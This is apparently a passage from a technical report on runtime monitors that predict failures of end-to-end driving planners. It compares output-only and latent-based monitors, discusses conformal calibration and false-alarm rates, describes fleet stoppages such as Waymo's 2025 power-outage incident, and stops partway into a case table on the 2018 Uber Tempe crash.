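Advani and colleagues recognised that their first four definitions of failure may be circular, because the label depends partly on the trajectory that the output-only monitor reads. The two physical definitions are a stricter test because their labels depend on the positions of other road users or on the road boundary, which the output-only monitor cannot read.

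The observable signals still predicted boundary contact better than the latents did. For clearance from other road users, the two were nearly equal, at 0.703 and 0.705. Average precision was 0.229 for the observable signals and 0.226 for the latents, both less than twice the prevalence of 0.128.

Equal performance at this level gives little support to an output-only monitor, because both monitors may be inadequate. It also doesn't show whether they miss the same failures. If the latents and the trajectory each revealed near-collisions that the other did not, a monitor using both could be considerably better than either monitor alone. The researchers recommend testing this by combining the inputs, but the results table has no combined monitor for clearance.

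### The same test on a lane-mapping model

The preprint also tests a second model, LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from seven cameras but does not plan a path. Advani and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if LaneSegNet's matched lanes were, on average, more than half a metre from the real ones. On 4,439 frames, a monitor using latents reached an AUROC of 0.780. One using features of the predicted lanes, such as their length, curvature and confidence, reached 0.825, and one using both reached 0.811.

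The researchers tried several ways of adding the latents:

| How they added the latents | Change in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As extra inputs, single training run | −0.0135 | −0.0347 to +0.0080 |
| As extra inputs, five training runs | +0.0061 | −0.0158 to +0.0273 |
| By combining the scores of two finished monitors | +0.0069 | −0.0021 to +0.0151 |

Repeating the training changed the sign of the result, which shows how much can depend on one run. All three intervals include zero.

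Unusual latents predicted failure better here than in VAD. Novelty in the bird's-eye-view features scored 0.729 without any examples of failure, so the poor result for novelty in VAD does not hold for every driving model.

LaneSegNet outputs a detailed description of the road, whereas a planner outputs a short list of waypoints. The result supports monitors that read rich outputs, such as lanes and objects. It is weaker evidence about a monitor that reads only state, command and trajectory. The failure definition measures only matched lanes, so it leaves out lanes that LaneSegNet missed or invented.

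### What RiskMonitor found in VAD's latents

Xiong and colleagues obtained much better predictions of near-collisions from the same planner. They too used nuScenes and a distance of one metre, and compared several monitors:

| Monitor | What it reads from VAD | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written rule** | Detected objects, their predicted paths and the planned trajectory | 0.72 | 0.38 |
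| **Small network** | Planning vector | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| **RiskMonitor, vectors only** | Planning vector and road-user vectors | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| **RiskMonitor with geometry** | The same vectors, the detected objects, their predicted paths and the planned trajectory | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The hand-written rule checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted path of any detected object. RiskMonitor instead uses a mechanism called attention to update the planning vector with information from each road user's vector, then computes a score. Its second version also receives the distance between the car and each road user at every future step.

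These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.70 in the audit by Advani and colleagues. They also tried a monitor with attention, using the 32 road-user vectors with VAD's highest confidence scores, but it reached only 0.697. RiskMonitor used up to 100 vectors and averaged four networks trained on different subsets of the data. The two studies also labeled failures differently, with RiskMonitor's label applying to 7.7% of VAD's frames and the audit's to 12.8%.

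The published figures do not show which of these differences explains the gap. If the label does, the audit's result holds for its own definition of a near-collision. If the inputs or the training do, the tie at 0.70 arose because the audit's monitors failed to use information in the latents.

RiskMonitor's results do not establish incremental value either, because Xiong and colleagues did not train a comparison monitor on state, command and trajectory, or one on the distances to road users without the vectors. They did find that adding the distances to a vectors-only monitor raised its AUROC by 6.2 percentage points in the planner UniAD. The hand-written rule's average precision did not differ significantly from the vectors-only monitor's on any of four planners. Much of the information about collisions therefore lies in the readable object list.

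#### Objects that the planner did not detect

The vectors could be most useful when an object is missing from that list. Xiong and colleagues looked separately at collisions with undetected objects. The vectors-only monitor's AUROC for these collisions was 0.82 to 0.89, depending on the planner, about the same as for the others. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless frames, it caught 12.5% to 51.7% of collisions with undetected objects, compared with 56.7% to 65.8% of those with detected objects.

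The researchers conclude that the vectors contain some information about objects that the planner overlooked. That would matter for the undetected pedestrian in the earlier example. But the monitor might give every plan made at a busy junction a higher risk score, even if the vectors contain nothing about the overlooked object. Comparing it with a monitor that had only the observable signals would help to distinguish these explanations. The worst result, 12.5%, was for UniAD, which passes only the objects it is tracking to its later stages. In one simulated run, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead and the vectors-only monitor raised no alarm.

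#### Braking in simulation

Xiong and colleagues ran their braking simulation on recreated camera images of dangerous situations. UniAD on its own collided in 63.9% of runs. The rate fell to 33.3% with the hand-written rule, 26.5% with the vectors-only monitor and 23.7% with RiskMonitor using both the vectors and the geometry.

The vectors made the greatest difference when another vehicle approached head-on. There, the rule reduced the collision rate only from 85.2% to 81.6%, while the vectors-only monitor reduced it to 43.6%. This favours access to latents over a simple check of the object list. But every scenario was an emergency, so braking too readily did not count against a monitor, and the comparison did not include an output-only monitor.

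### REDOUBT and the value of unfamiliarity

*REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, combines latents with signals from the planner's output. One of the system's two parts estimates how familiar a scene is. It uses a network trained to transform a simple random distribution, step by step, into the distribution of latents from the training scenes. Running this transformation backwards gives the probability of a new scene.

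The other part predicts whether the planned trajectory will lead to a collision, leave the drivable area or differ greatly from what a human would do. To train it without recorded crashes, the researchers cover the car's outline with circles and measure the distance from each circle to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The penalty for a likely collision grows exponentially as a circle gets closer. Both parts also use the planner's confidence in its candidate trajectories.

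REDOUBT accepts a plan only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. It would reject a confident plan in an unfamiliar scene, while a check of the output's uncertainty alone would accept that plan. Wang and colleagues report that both the scene check and the decision check outperformed earlier methods on nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners.

Xiong and colleagues' success with unfamiliarity is consistent with its failure in VAD, because the planners, data and methods all differ. They point out that REDOUBT assumes correct information about objects and lanes, so its test does not cover a pedestrian whom the perception system misses. REDOUBT also outperformed other detectors of unfamiliar scenes, but this does not show that it would improve a monitor that already has state, command and trajectory.

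The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues likewise rates internal monitoring highest for detecting unfamiliar inputs, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks on perception networks. The rating summarises separate publications with different tasks and datasets, so it can't show how much internal representations would improve failure prediction for a given planner. The output monitors in the survey mostly use a network's confidence, which is a different kind of signal from a planned trajectory combined with the vehicle's motion.

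### Predicting failures from outside the planner

Test drives at BMW provide evidence from outside the recorded datasets. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn and colleagues predicted disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over. They treated the car as a black box, using only its state and the number of objects it had detected. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021), they used sequences of planned trajectories, with data from over six months of driving that included more than 2,600 disengagements.

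Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, reports the average accuracy of each type of input:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Vehicle state** | 78.8% |
| **Planned trajectories** | 79.6% |
| **Camera images** | 85.1% |
| **All three** | 89.1% |

The combined monitor predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%. These results show that useful prediction is possible without latents. Camera images did better than either state or trajectory, which suggests that those two inputs lack some useful information. None of the four figures is for state and trajectory together, so the exact contribution of the images remains unclear. A monitor could read the cameras directly, without access to the planner's internal values.

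Kuhn's monitors take sequences as input, whereas the 24 numbers in the VAD test describe a single moment. A planner may produce trajectories that each look reasonable but are inconsistent from one frame to the next. An output-only monitor with a few seconds of history could detect this, so the audit may understate how well observable signals predict failures.

Learning from past disengagements has limits. A human may take over out of caution, or fail to take over when they should. TUM (2021), the university where Kuhn did this work, also acknowledges that the monitor can recognise only the kinds of situations it has seen before.

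### Why vehicle state does so well on nuScenes

Vehicle state is unusually informative on nuScenes, and Advani and colleagues cite three earlier projects on this point. AD-MLP, a simple planner, achieved competitive results from the car's own motion, without sensing the road. The BEV-Planner paper found that end-to-end planners depend heavily on vehicle state. The AdaptiveAD paper attributed this partly to designs that mix vehicle state into the planner too early.

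This shortcut could affect the VAD result in two ways. A car that is driving steadily usually keeps doing so, which gives an observable baseline an advantage it might lose in traffic where the right action depends on what other road users do. The planner may also have learned to rely on the car's motion, so its latents would mostly duplicate that information. If a planner relied more on the road scene, its latents could be more informative, and reading them could add more to what the baseline already provides.

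The audit's comparison is fair despite the shortcut. A monitor on a real vehicle would have the vehicle state, so any test of latents has to include it. However, the result might not hold on other roads or with other planners.

### From "no resolved improvement" to "unnecessary"

Advani and colleagues claim only that good failure prediction by a latent monitor does not show that the monitor needs its planner's latents. A manufacturer might cite their audit to argue that the latents are unnecessary, but several features of the experiment could have concealed a real benefit. Advani and colleagues also say that more models and datasets are needed to find out how widely their results apply.

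The features were coarse. For VAD, the researchers averaged the bird's-eye-view grid over its whole area. If a grid had 10,000 cells and a pedestrian affected ten of them, averaging would shrink the pedestrian's effect a thousandfold. The researchers used the grid and the camera features only to detect unusual scenes, and never trained a monitor on them with labelled failures. Earlier layers may be worth examining, because Schotschneider and colleagues describe a study of object detectors in which these layers were more useful for detecting missed objects than the final layer.

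The monitors were small, and a network with two hidden layers may not find a complicated pattern in 536 numbers. The researchers partly addressed this by training another model to predict the output monitor's errors from the latents, but again found no clear improvement. RiskMonitor's higher scores are still a reason to try larger monitors.

The labels came from recorded drives in which VAD never controlled the car, so nobody observed what would have happened if the car had followed its plans. A plan that passes within a metre of a parked van may be harmless, while one that looks safe may leave the car in a bad position for the next few seconds.

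**The number of independent scenes was small.** The first failure definition covers 5,119 frames, but nuScenes has only 150 validation scenes, and frames from the same scene are strongly correlated. When Xiong and colleagues compared their two versions of RiskMonitor on VAD, the confidence interval for the difference in AUROC was 2.9 to 8.3 percentage points. A test with that much uncertainty could easily miss a gain of one or two points.

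If the confidence interval includes zero, the latents might add nothing. But before concluding that a monitor can do without them, an authority also has to rule out a gain large enough to matter. When medical researchers test whether a cheaper treatment is as good as an established one, they set in advance the largest loss they would accept, called a non-inferiority margin, but the audit has no such margin.

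If an authority had decided beforehand to ignore gains in AUROC below 0.03, all three LaneSegNet intervals would support a monitor without latents. With a margin of 0.01, only the interval from the single training run would, because the upper limits of the other two are 0.0273 and 0.0151. Someone who chose the margin after seeing these results could reach either conclusion.

Even a margin of 0.01 may be too large for rare, severe failures. In the example with 1,000 frames, a latent that revealed two otherwise undetectable failures out of 140 raised the AUROC by only 0.008. If those two were the frames with an undetected pedestrian, they could matter more than the other 138. An authority should therefore set a separate margin for the failures it considers most serious, for example on the share of near-collisions with undetected road users that the monitor misses.

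Given the audit's results, a manufacturer that wants to use a latent monitor should now compare it with a monitor that receives all the observable signals. A manufacturer that wants to leave the latents out needs the same comparison for its own planner. Advani and colleagues have released failure labels for 61,432 samples from their two models, so other researchers can repeat the VAD test with larger monitors.

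The most useful repeat would use RiskMonitor's type of network to predict clearance from other road users, first from the observable signals alone and then with the vectors added. It would need more driving than nuScenes provides. If the uncertainty were similar to that in the RiskMonitor comparison, narrowing the interval to ±1 percentage point would take roughly 1,100 scenes, about seven times as many as that comparison used.

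## From a monitor's score to a safety claim

A larger experiment could show which monitor ranks failures better, but an authority cannot work out from an AUROC how many failures a monitor will miss or how often it will stop the car unnecessarily, because both depend on the alarm threshold.

A robotics experiment shows how misleading the ranking score can be. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a latent monitor for OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. The monitor identified the moments shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the warning threshold so that 95% of scores in runs with normal camera images fell below it, but the monitor still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run with those images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs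 with normal images in the main experiment.

### Missed failures and false alarms on the VAD frames

Advani and colleagues also report the failure rate after each of their VAD monitors rejects the 20% of frames it ranks as riskiest. Under their first definition of failure, a mean error above 2 m or a collision, VAD failed in 1,606 of all 5,119 frames. Among the 4,095 frames left after rejection, the failure rate was 17.05% for the monitor with the observable signals and 20.00% for the one with the planning latents.

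The monitor's errors can be calculated from these rates. With the observable signals, it accepted 4,095 frames, of which 17.05%, or 698, were failures. It therefore missed 43% of the 1,606 failures and caught the other 908. It rejected 1,024 frames in total, so 116 of the rejected frames were sound, or 3.3% of the 3,513 sound frames.

| Monitor | Failures missed | Sound frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
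| **Observable signals** | 698 (43%) | 116 (3.3%) |
| **Planning latents** | 819 (51%) | 237 (6.7%) |
| **Both** | 721 (45%) | 139 (4.0%) |
| **A perfect monitor** | 582 (36%) | 0 |

Even a perfect monitor would miss 582 of the 1,606 failures, because it can reject only 1,024 frames. Much of the 43% therefore comes from the 20% limit, so an applicant should report both error rates at the threshold the car will use.

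None of the failures behind the 43% figure was a crash, so a manufacturer could not use a low miss rate on this benchmark as evidence of a low crash rate.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Almost a third of the benchmark frames are failures. If a planner on the road fails in one frame in 100,000 and the monitor's two error rates stay the same, the monitor has a 56.5% chance of catching that failure and also flags about 3,300 of the other 99,999 frames. Dividing 3,300 by 0.565 gives about 5,800, so only about one alarm in 5,800 is true. The AUROC is the same as on the benchmark, where 89% of the alarms were true.

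At two frames a second, a car produces 7,200 frames an hour, and this monitor would flag about 240 of them. Even if each alarm lasted ten frames, the car would have 24 false alarms an hour, too many for any operator to let each one trigger a stop.

For half of its alarms to be true, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one sound frame in 177,000 while still catching the same share of failures. The benchmark is far too small to show this. Even if the monitor had flagged none of the 3,513 sound frames, and those frames were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below about one in 1,200. An applicant therefore needs many hours of ordinary driving to measure false alarms, and a separate collection of planner failures to measure misses.

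### Errors that the monitor shares with the planner

For the failures that get past the monitor, the governing formula is:

unsafe rate = planner failure rate × P(miss | planner failure)

The last term is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm in time, given that the planner has failed. If a planner fails once every 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 5% of failures, a failure without a timely alarm occurs once every 200,000 hours on average.

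The 5% miss rate has to be measured on the planner's own failures. If a manufacturer instead creates test failures by shifting good trajectories sideways, the monitor might catch 95% of them because they look odd. That figure would not apply to failures like the undetected pedestrian, where the trajectory looks normal and the monitor may make the same error as the planner.

> **Example: Shared errors and the miss rate**
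>
> Suppose 20% of the planner's failures come from an error that the monitor shares and always misses, and the monitor misses 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24, or 24% instead of 5%, and one failure now goes undetected about every 42,000 hours. Reducing the monitor's miss rate on the other failures to 1% lowers the overall rate only to 20.8%. Halving the share of failures that the monitor always misses, while it still misses 5% of all the others, lowers the overall rate to 14.5%.

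The AUROC can hide this problem. If a monitor scores 80% of failures above every sound frame but scores the other 20% exactly like sound frames, its AUROC is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.90. The observable signals reached the same figure for VAD under the first definition of failure. That figure alone can't show whether VAD's monitor has such a blind spot, so an authority needs the miss rate for each cause of failure.

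### How early an alarm has to come

An alarm that comes too late should also count as a miss. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance of v × d during a delay of d seconds before the brakes act. It then needs v²/2a to stop at a constant deceleration of a. Dividing the total by v gives the shortest useful warning before the car would reach a stationary obstacle:

warning time = d + v/2a

The table assumes a delay of half a second and braking rates of 6 m/s² and 4 m/s². The first rate comes from the RiskMonitor experiment, and the second is the target that the EU regulation sets for most minimal risk manoeuvres.

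| Speed | Warning needed at 6 m/s² | Warning needed at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| **10 m/s (36 km/h)** | 1.33 s | 1.75 s |
| **20 m/s (72 km/h)** | 2.17 s | 3.00 s |
| **30 m/s (108 km/h)** | 3.00 s | 4.25 s |

VAD plans only three seconds ahead, and the labels in the audit cover the same period. At 30 m/s with the gentler braking, the alarm would have to come more than four seconds before the collision. A monitor trained on these labels has no examples of collisions that far ahead.

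Frame-level results can also give credit for alarms that come too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the six frames before a collision are half a second apart, starting three seconds before impact. A monitor that flags the last three catches half of the failure frames, and its first alarm comes 1.5 seconds before impact. If the car starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second after that alarm, it stops in time from 10 m/s, but from 20 m/s it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h).

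*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) offers a better way to count misses in aircraft testing. An unsafe flight counts as a miss unless the alert comes at least 0.25 seconds before the failure. An assessor could apply the same rule to cars, with a minimum warning time that depends on speed and on the fallback. A quarter of a second would be far too short for any of the cases in the table.

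### How many failures a test needs

Suppose an applicant claims that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of planner failures. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the monitor would catch n independent failures in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The applicant therefore needs about 299 detected failures with no miss to support the claim at 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the required total rises to 473. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, the applicant needs 2,995 failures without a miss.

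The failures have to be independent, and frames from the same scene are not. The 1,606 failures in the VAD test come from at most 150 scenes. Even if all 150 scenes had contained a separate failure and a monitor had caught every one, that would only support a claim that it misses less than about 2% of failures.

A large total also can't support a claim about each type of failure. If only three of the 299 failures involved an undetected pedestrian and the monitor caught all three, its true miss rate for such failures could be as high as 63%. An authority that wants a 1% limit for undetected pedestrians needs 299 failures of that type.

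Road driving alone is unlikely to provide the 299 failures, since at one failure in 10,000 hours they would take about three million hours to collect. Most will have to come from simulation and staged tests, so the applicant also has to show that these failures resemble the ones the planner produces in traffic. The monitor and its threshold must stay fixed throughout testing. If engineers adjust the threshold after each miss, the final run of successes is much weaker evidence.

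### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold so that the probability of one type of error has a provable limit. In a simple version, a manufacturer collects 99 planner failures not used for training and sets the threshold at the lowest risk score among them. If the next failure is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the failure only if its score ranks last, which has a 1% chance of happening. This limit holds for both good and bad monitors because it depends only on the order of the scores.

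In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built a driver warning system this way. It predicts how close other road users will come and calibrates its threshold on recorded dangerous situations. On nuScenes, the share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed below the chosen limit of 5%, with few false alarms. They recommend about 30 dangerous examples for that limit.

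This is fewer than the 59 failures that a test without misses would need for the same limit, because the guarantee is weaker. With 99 failures, the 1% is the miss rate averaged over all the sets of 99 that the manufacturer might have collected. For the set it did collect, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the true miss rate is above 1%. With 299 failures, that chance falls to about 5%, the same result as before.

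A limit on misses also doesn't limit false alarms, since a monitor that always raises an alarm never misses. Luo and colleagues prove that, for methods that use only the order of the scores, a strict limit on misses forces many false alarms when there is little data. With 50 failures and a 1% limit, such a monitor has to flag at least 49% of harmless situations. More informative data can reduce false alarms. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a warning system for a quadcopter raised fewer of them when the researchers added recordings of safe flights to 25 unsafe ones.

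An assessor should also check which error the guarantee covers, because a manufacturer could accurately claim a 95% conformal guarantee for a monitor that limits either false alarms or missed failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, sets its monitor's threshold using successful robot runs. This limits false alarms in further successful runs, but it puts no limit on missed failures.

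#### The exchangeability assumption

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. If the calibration failures all come from dry roads and the next one happens in snow, the monitor may give it an unusually low score, and the 1% figure no longer holds. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that real deployments rarely preserve exchangeability. Its planner tests for exchangeability and, if it detects a violation, switches to a method that keeps the average error rate over time near a target, although many errors could still occur within a single week.

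Frames from the same drive are a further difficulty. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) addresses this by calibrating on whole driving sessions. The method predicts how close a planned trajectory will come to other road users over four seconds, then subtracts a safety correction derived from sessions in which the prediction was too optimistic. It certifies the trajectory if the remaining distance is zero or more. Chang and Ahmed used 150 sessions for calibration and another 150 for testing, with one trajectory from each.

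With a target of 90%, the corrected distance was a valid lower limit in 93.3% to 96.7% of the test sessions. But when the method used a single predicted future and a separate calibration for each city, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. A guarantee for the three cities together does not apply to each city separately. The difference in corrections nearly disappeared when Chang and Ahmed averaged over the worst of several predicted futures, although each city had only 50 calibration sessions.

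The guarantee limits wrong certificates as a share of all sessions, not as a share of certificates issued. At a 10% limit, a system that certified only one session in ten could be wrong every time without breaking the guarantee. The observed rate of wrong certificates was 2% of all sessions or less. Lowering the limit to one session in 100,000 would require about 100,000 calibration sessions. The guarantee also does not cover a car that replans continuously while driving. Covering that case would require calibrating the complete system over whole drives.

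### The cost of needless stops

A monitor that raises 5,800 false alarms for every true one could cause more crashes than it prevents. Even if every true alarm prevents a crash, the monitor does net harm when more than one in 5,800 needless stops causes a crash of the same severity.

This calculation treats the stops as separate events, but one cause can affect many cars at once. Luo and colleagues similarly point out that missed warnings matter more to a company with a large fleet if they occur together. The researchers found little correlation between misses in two driving datasets, but recordings of ordinary drives are unlikely to include an event that affects a whole city.

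San Francisco had such an event on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) states that these requests began to rise far above their usual number at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, some cars waited at junctions, and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

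Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in a category for cars that need outside help to proceed. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that the car later continued by itself in over 96% of cases. The filing does not describe the requests for help as alarms from a planner's monitor, but the effect on other traffic is the same, because an uncertain system stops the car and waits.

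The check had worked well enough in smaller outages. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the check as a precaution during early deployment, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. The problem was the number of simultaneous requests. If a remote team can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receives 300, nobody waits long. If 1,200 arrive in one hour, 600 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last car in the queue must wait another hour.

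These delays affected people outside the cars. Video shown at a city hearing captured fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. Robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

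A second fleet stopped in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. The stoppage affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, according to a traffic police officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026), and the police attributed it to a "system failure". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for hours and videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped cars, but no injuries were reported. The initial reports do not establish whether a monitor played any part.

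Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. To test a runtime monitor, a regulator could ask the operator to simulate an event that could trigger it across the whole fleet at once, such as dark traffic lights, dense smoke or a faulty software update. The operator would report how many cars stop, where, and how long the last one waits for help. Since the outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as having a power cut so that its cars ask for confirmation less often. The same simulation could show whether such changes keep the queue for help short enough.

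## Hazards that state, command and trajectory do not reveal

Simulating an event that affects a whole fleet tests what happens when many cars raise alarms at once. It can't reveal hazards that leave a monitor's inputs unchanged, because those hazards don't trigger an alarm. For an output-only monitor, these are the hazards that do not appear in the state, command or trajectory.

### Two scenes with the same signals

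The argument against relying on an output-only monitor has three premises:

1. The monitor computes its score only from the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned trajectory.
2. In some pairs of scenes all these signals are the same, although one scene contains a hazard and the other does not.
3. The same inputs always give the same score.

Both scenes therefore get the same score. At any threshold, the monitor flags either both scenes, which is a false alarm in the harmless one, or neither, which is a missed alarm in the dangerous one. A larger network or more training data can't change this, and neither can randomizing the alarm. If the monitor raised an alarm in each scene with probability q, it would miss the hazard with probability 1 − q and raise a false alarm with probability q, so the two error probabilities would always add up to 1.

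In the earlier example, a car drives at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian 25 metres ahead whom its planner has not detected. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 13.3 metres to stop, so an alarm has to come within about 1.2 seconds. During that time every new plan is a straight line at 10 m/s, as it would be on an empty street, so storing the last few seconds of data gives a monitor no more information.

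A monitor that sees only the state, command and trajectory can learn at most how often a car driving straight at 10 m/s has an undetected pedestrian in its path. If this is true of one such frame in 50,000, a perfectly trained monitor would assign all 50,000 frames a risk of 0.00002. To catch the pedestrian, it would have to stop every car driving normally along a city street at that speed.

The second premise is the one to test, because real signals are never identical to the last digit and a partly recognised pedestrian may leave traces in the plan. Other people's behaviour can also reveal the hazard, for example when the driver ahead brakes for the pedestrian and the planner slows down in response.

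A weaker version of the argument allows for such traces. It uses the total variation distance, which measures how much the signals in scenes with a given hazard differ from those in scenes without it. The distance is 0 if the signals have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if they never overlap. For any monitor and any threshold:

share of hazards caught − share of harmless scenes flagged ≤ total variation distance

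If the distance for undetected pedestrians is 0.05 and the monitor is allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless scenes, it can catch no more than 6% of those pedestrians, whatever its design.

A monitor that reads the latents has the same problem if they contain no information about the pedestrian. Each step from camera image to latents to trajectory can erase a difference between two scenes, and later steps cannot restore it.

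### Predicting many failures without covering every hazard

A manufacturer can correctly reply that planner failures don't happen at random. They may be more common at high speed, in turns or when the trajectory changes abruptly, and an output-only monitor can detect all of these conditions. This helps to explain why the observable signals predicted several kinds of VAD failure well.

The reply establishes that the monitor predicts well on average over the mix of failures in the test data. It does not establish coverage, the share of each type of failure that the monitor catches. If most failures in the data are speed errors, a monitor can score well without catching any case of an undetected pedestrian.

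A simulation experiment shows how far average prediction and coverage can diverge. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, let three planners control a simulated car on the routes of the public benchmark Bench2Drive. The failures were collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. The planner's own driving led to these failures, unlike in the recorded drives used to audit VAD.

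The researchers trained a latent monitor on the planners' vectors for other road users, the car itself and the map. They compared it with other monitors, including one that measures how much the planner's recent trajectories and controls change and so resembles an output-only monitor with a memory. In the table, a failure counts as caught if the monitor raised an alarm in the two seconds before it, at a threshold that flagged no more than 5% of harmless frames.

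| Planner | AUROC, plan changes | AUROC, latents | Failures caught, plan changes | Failures caught, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DriveTransformer** | 0.715 | 0.833 | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| **UniAD** | 0.751 | 0.868 | 57.3% | 72.5% |
| **VAD** | 0.810 | 0.853 | 72.3% | 71.3% |

The latent monitor ranked frames better for DriveTransformer, VAD and UniAD, but it caught more failures only for UniAD. The experiment supports latent monitors more than the VAD audit did, but it does not measure how much the latents add to the state, command and trajectory, because it did not compare a monitor given those three inputs with one given the same inputs plus the latents.

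Coverage also varied by failure type. Liang and colleagues trained the latent monitor to produce separate scores for three types. Using these scores, the monitor caught 86.7% of VAD's first collisions with static objects but only 61.2% of those with vehicles and pedestrians. For UniAD it caught 75.0% of static collisions and half of the rule violations. An applicant with an output-only monitor should supply the same breakdown, with undetected road users as a separate type.

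### Five kinds of hidden hazard

Traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often take its perception for granted, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. An output-only monitor has the same limitation, because it assesses a trajectory without any information about what surrounds the car. At least five kinds of hazard can exist alongside a trajectory that looks reasonable. Each has a harmless counterpart with the same signals:

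| Hazard | Dangerous scene | Harmless scene with the same signals | What a monitor would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undetected or misclassified object** | The planner overlooks a pedestrian in its lane | The lane is empty | That something is there, from other sensors or a trace in the latents |
| **Occlusion** | A parked van hides a child who is about to cross | There is no van and no child | Which parts of the road the sensors cannot see |
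| **Misread signal or rule** | The car passes a school bus with its stop arm out | The car passes a parked bus | What the signal is and what the law requires |
| **Wrong prediction** | A cyclist turns across the car's path | The cyclist rides straight on, as the planner expected | How the cyclist has been moving |
| **Unnoticed exit from the ODD** | The car drives in a closed freeway lane | The lane is open | Current conditions and the limits of the ODD |

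A planner can overlook an object that was common in its training data, or it can encounter something new. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the model has no category for dogs. An overturned truck belongs to a familiar category but looks unlike most trucks in the training data. The researchers also warn that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones can be dangerous.

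Occlusion is difficult even for an independent checker, because the van may block its sensors too. Suppose the child could step out eight metres ahead. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within eight metres only from about 7 m/s (26 km/h) or less. Driving at 10 m/s is too fast here, although it may be safe on the same street without the van. To detect the danger before the child appears, a monitor needs data on where the van is and how much of the road it hides.

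Two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 involved other hazards. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before an obstruction temporarily hid the officer. Occlusion therefore contributed to the misread signal.

The other recall concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. From the state, command and trajectory, this would look like normal freeway driving. Whether a closed lane lies outside the ODD depends on the manufacturer's definition. An output-only monitor can detect some departures from the ODD, such as an ADS designed for up to 60 km/h driving at 80 km/h, because the vehicle state includes speed. None of the monitor's inputs directly shows traffic cones or fog.

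### Three investigated cases

Public accounts describe the following three cases in some detail, but the investigators did not test any of the monitors discussed here. Whether each type of monitor could have raised an alarm is an inference from those accounts.

#### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental ADS, and its safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the car's data. *Blind Spot*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail on the last 1.5 seconds.

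| Time before impact | What the ADS did | What state, command and trajectory showed |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6 s** | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | A speed of 44 mph where the limit was 45 mph, with a right turn planned at the next junction |
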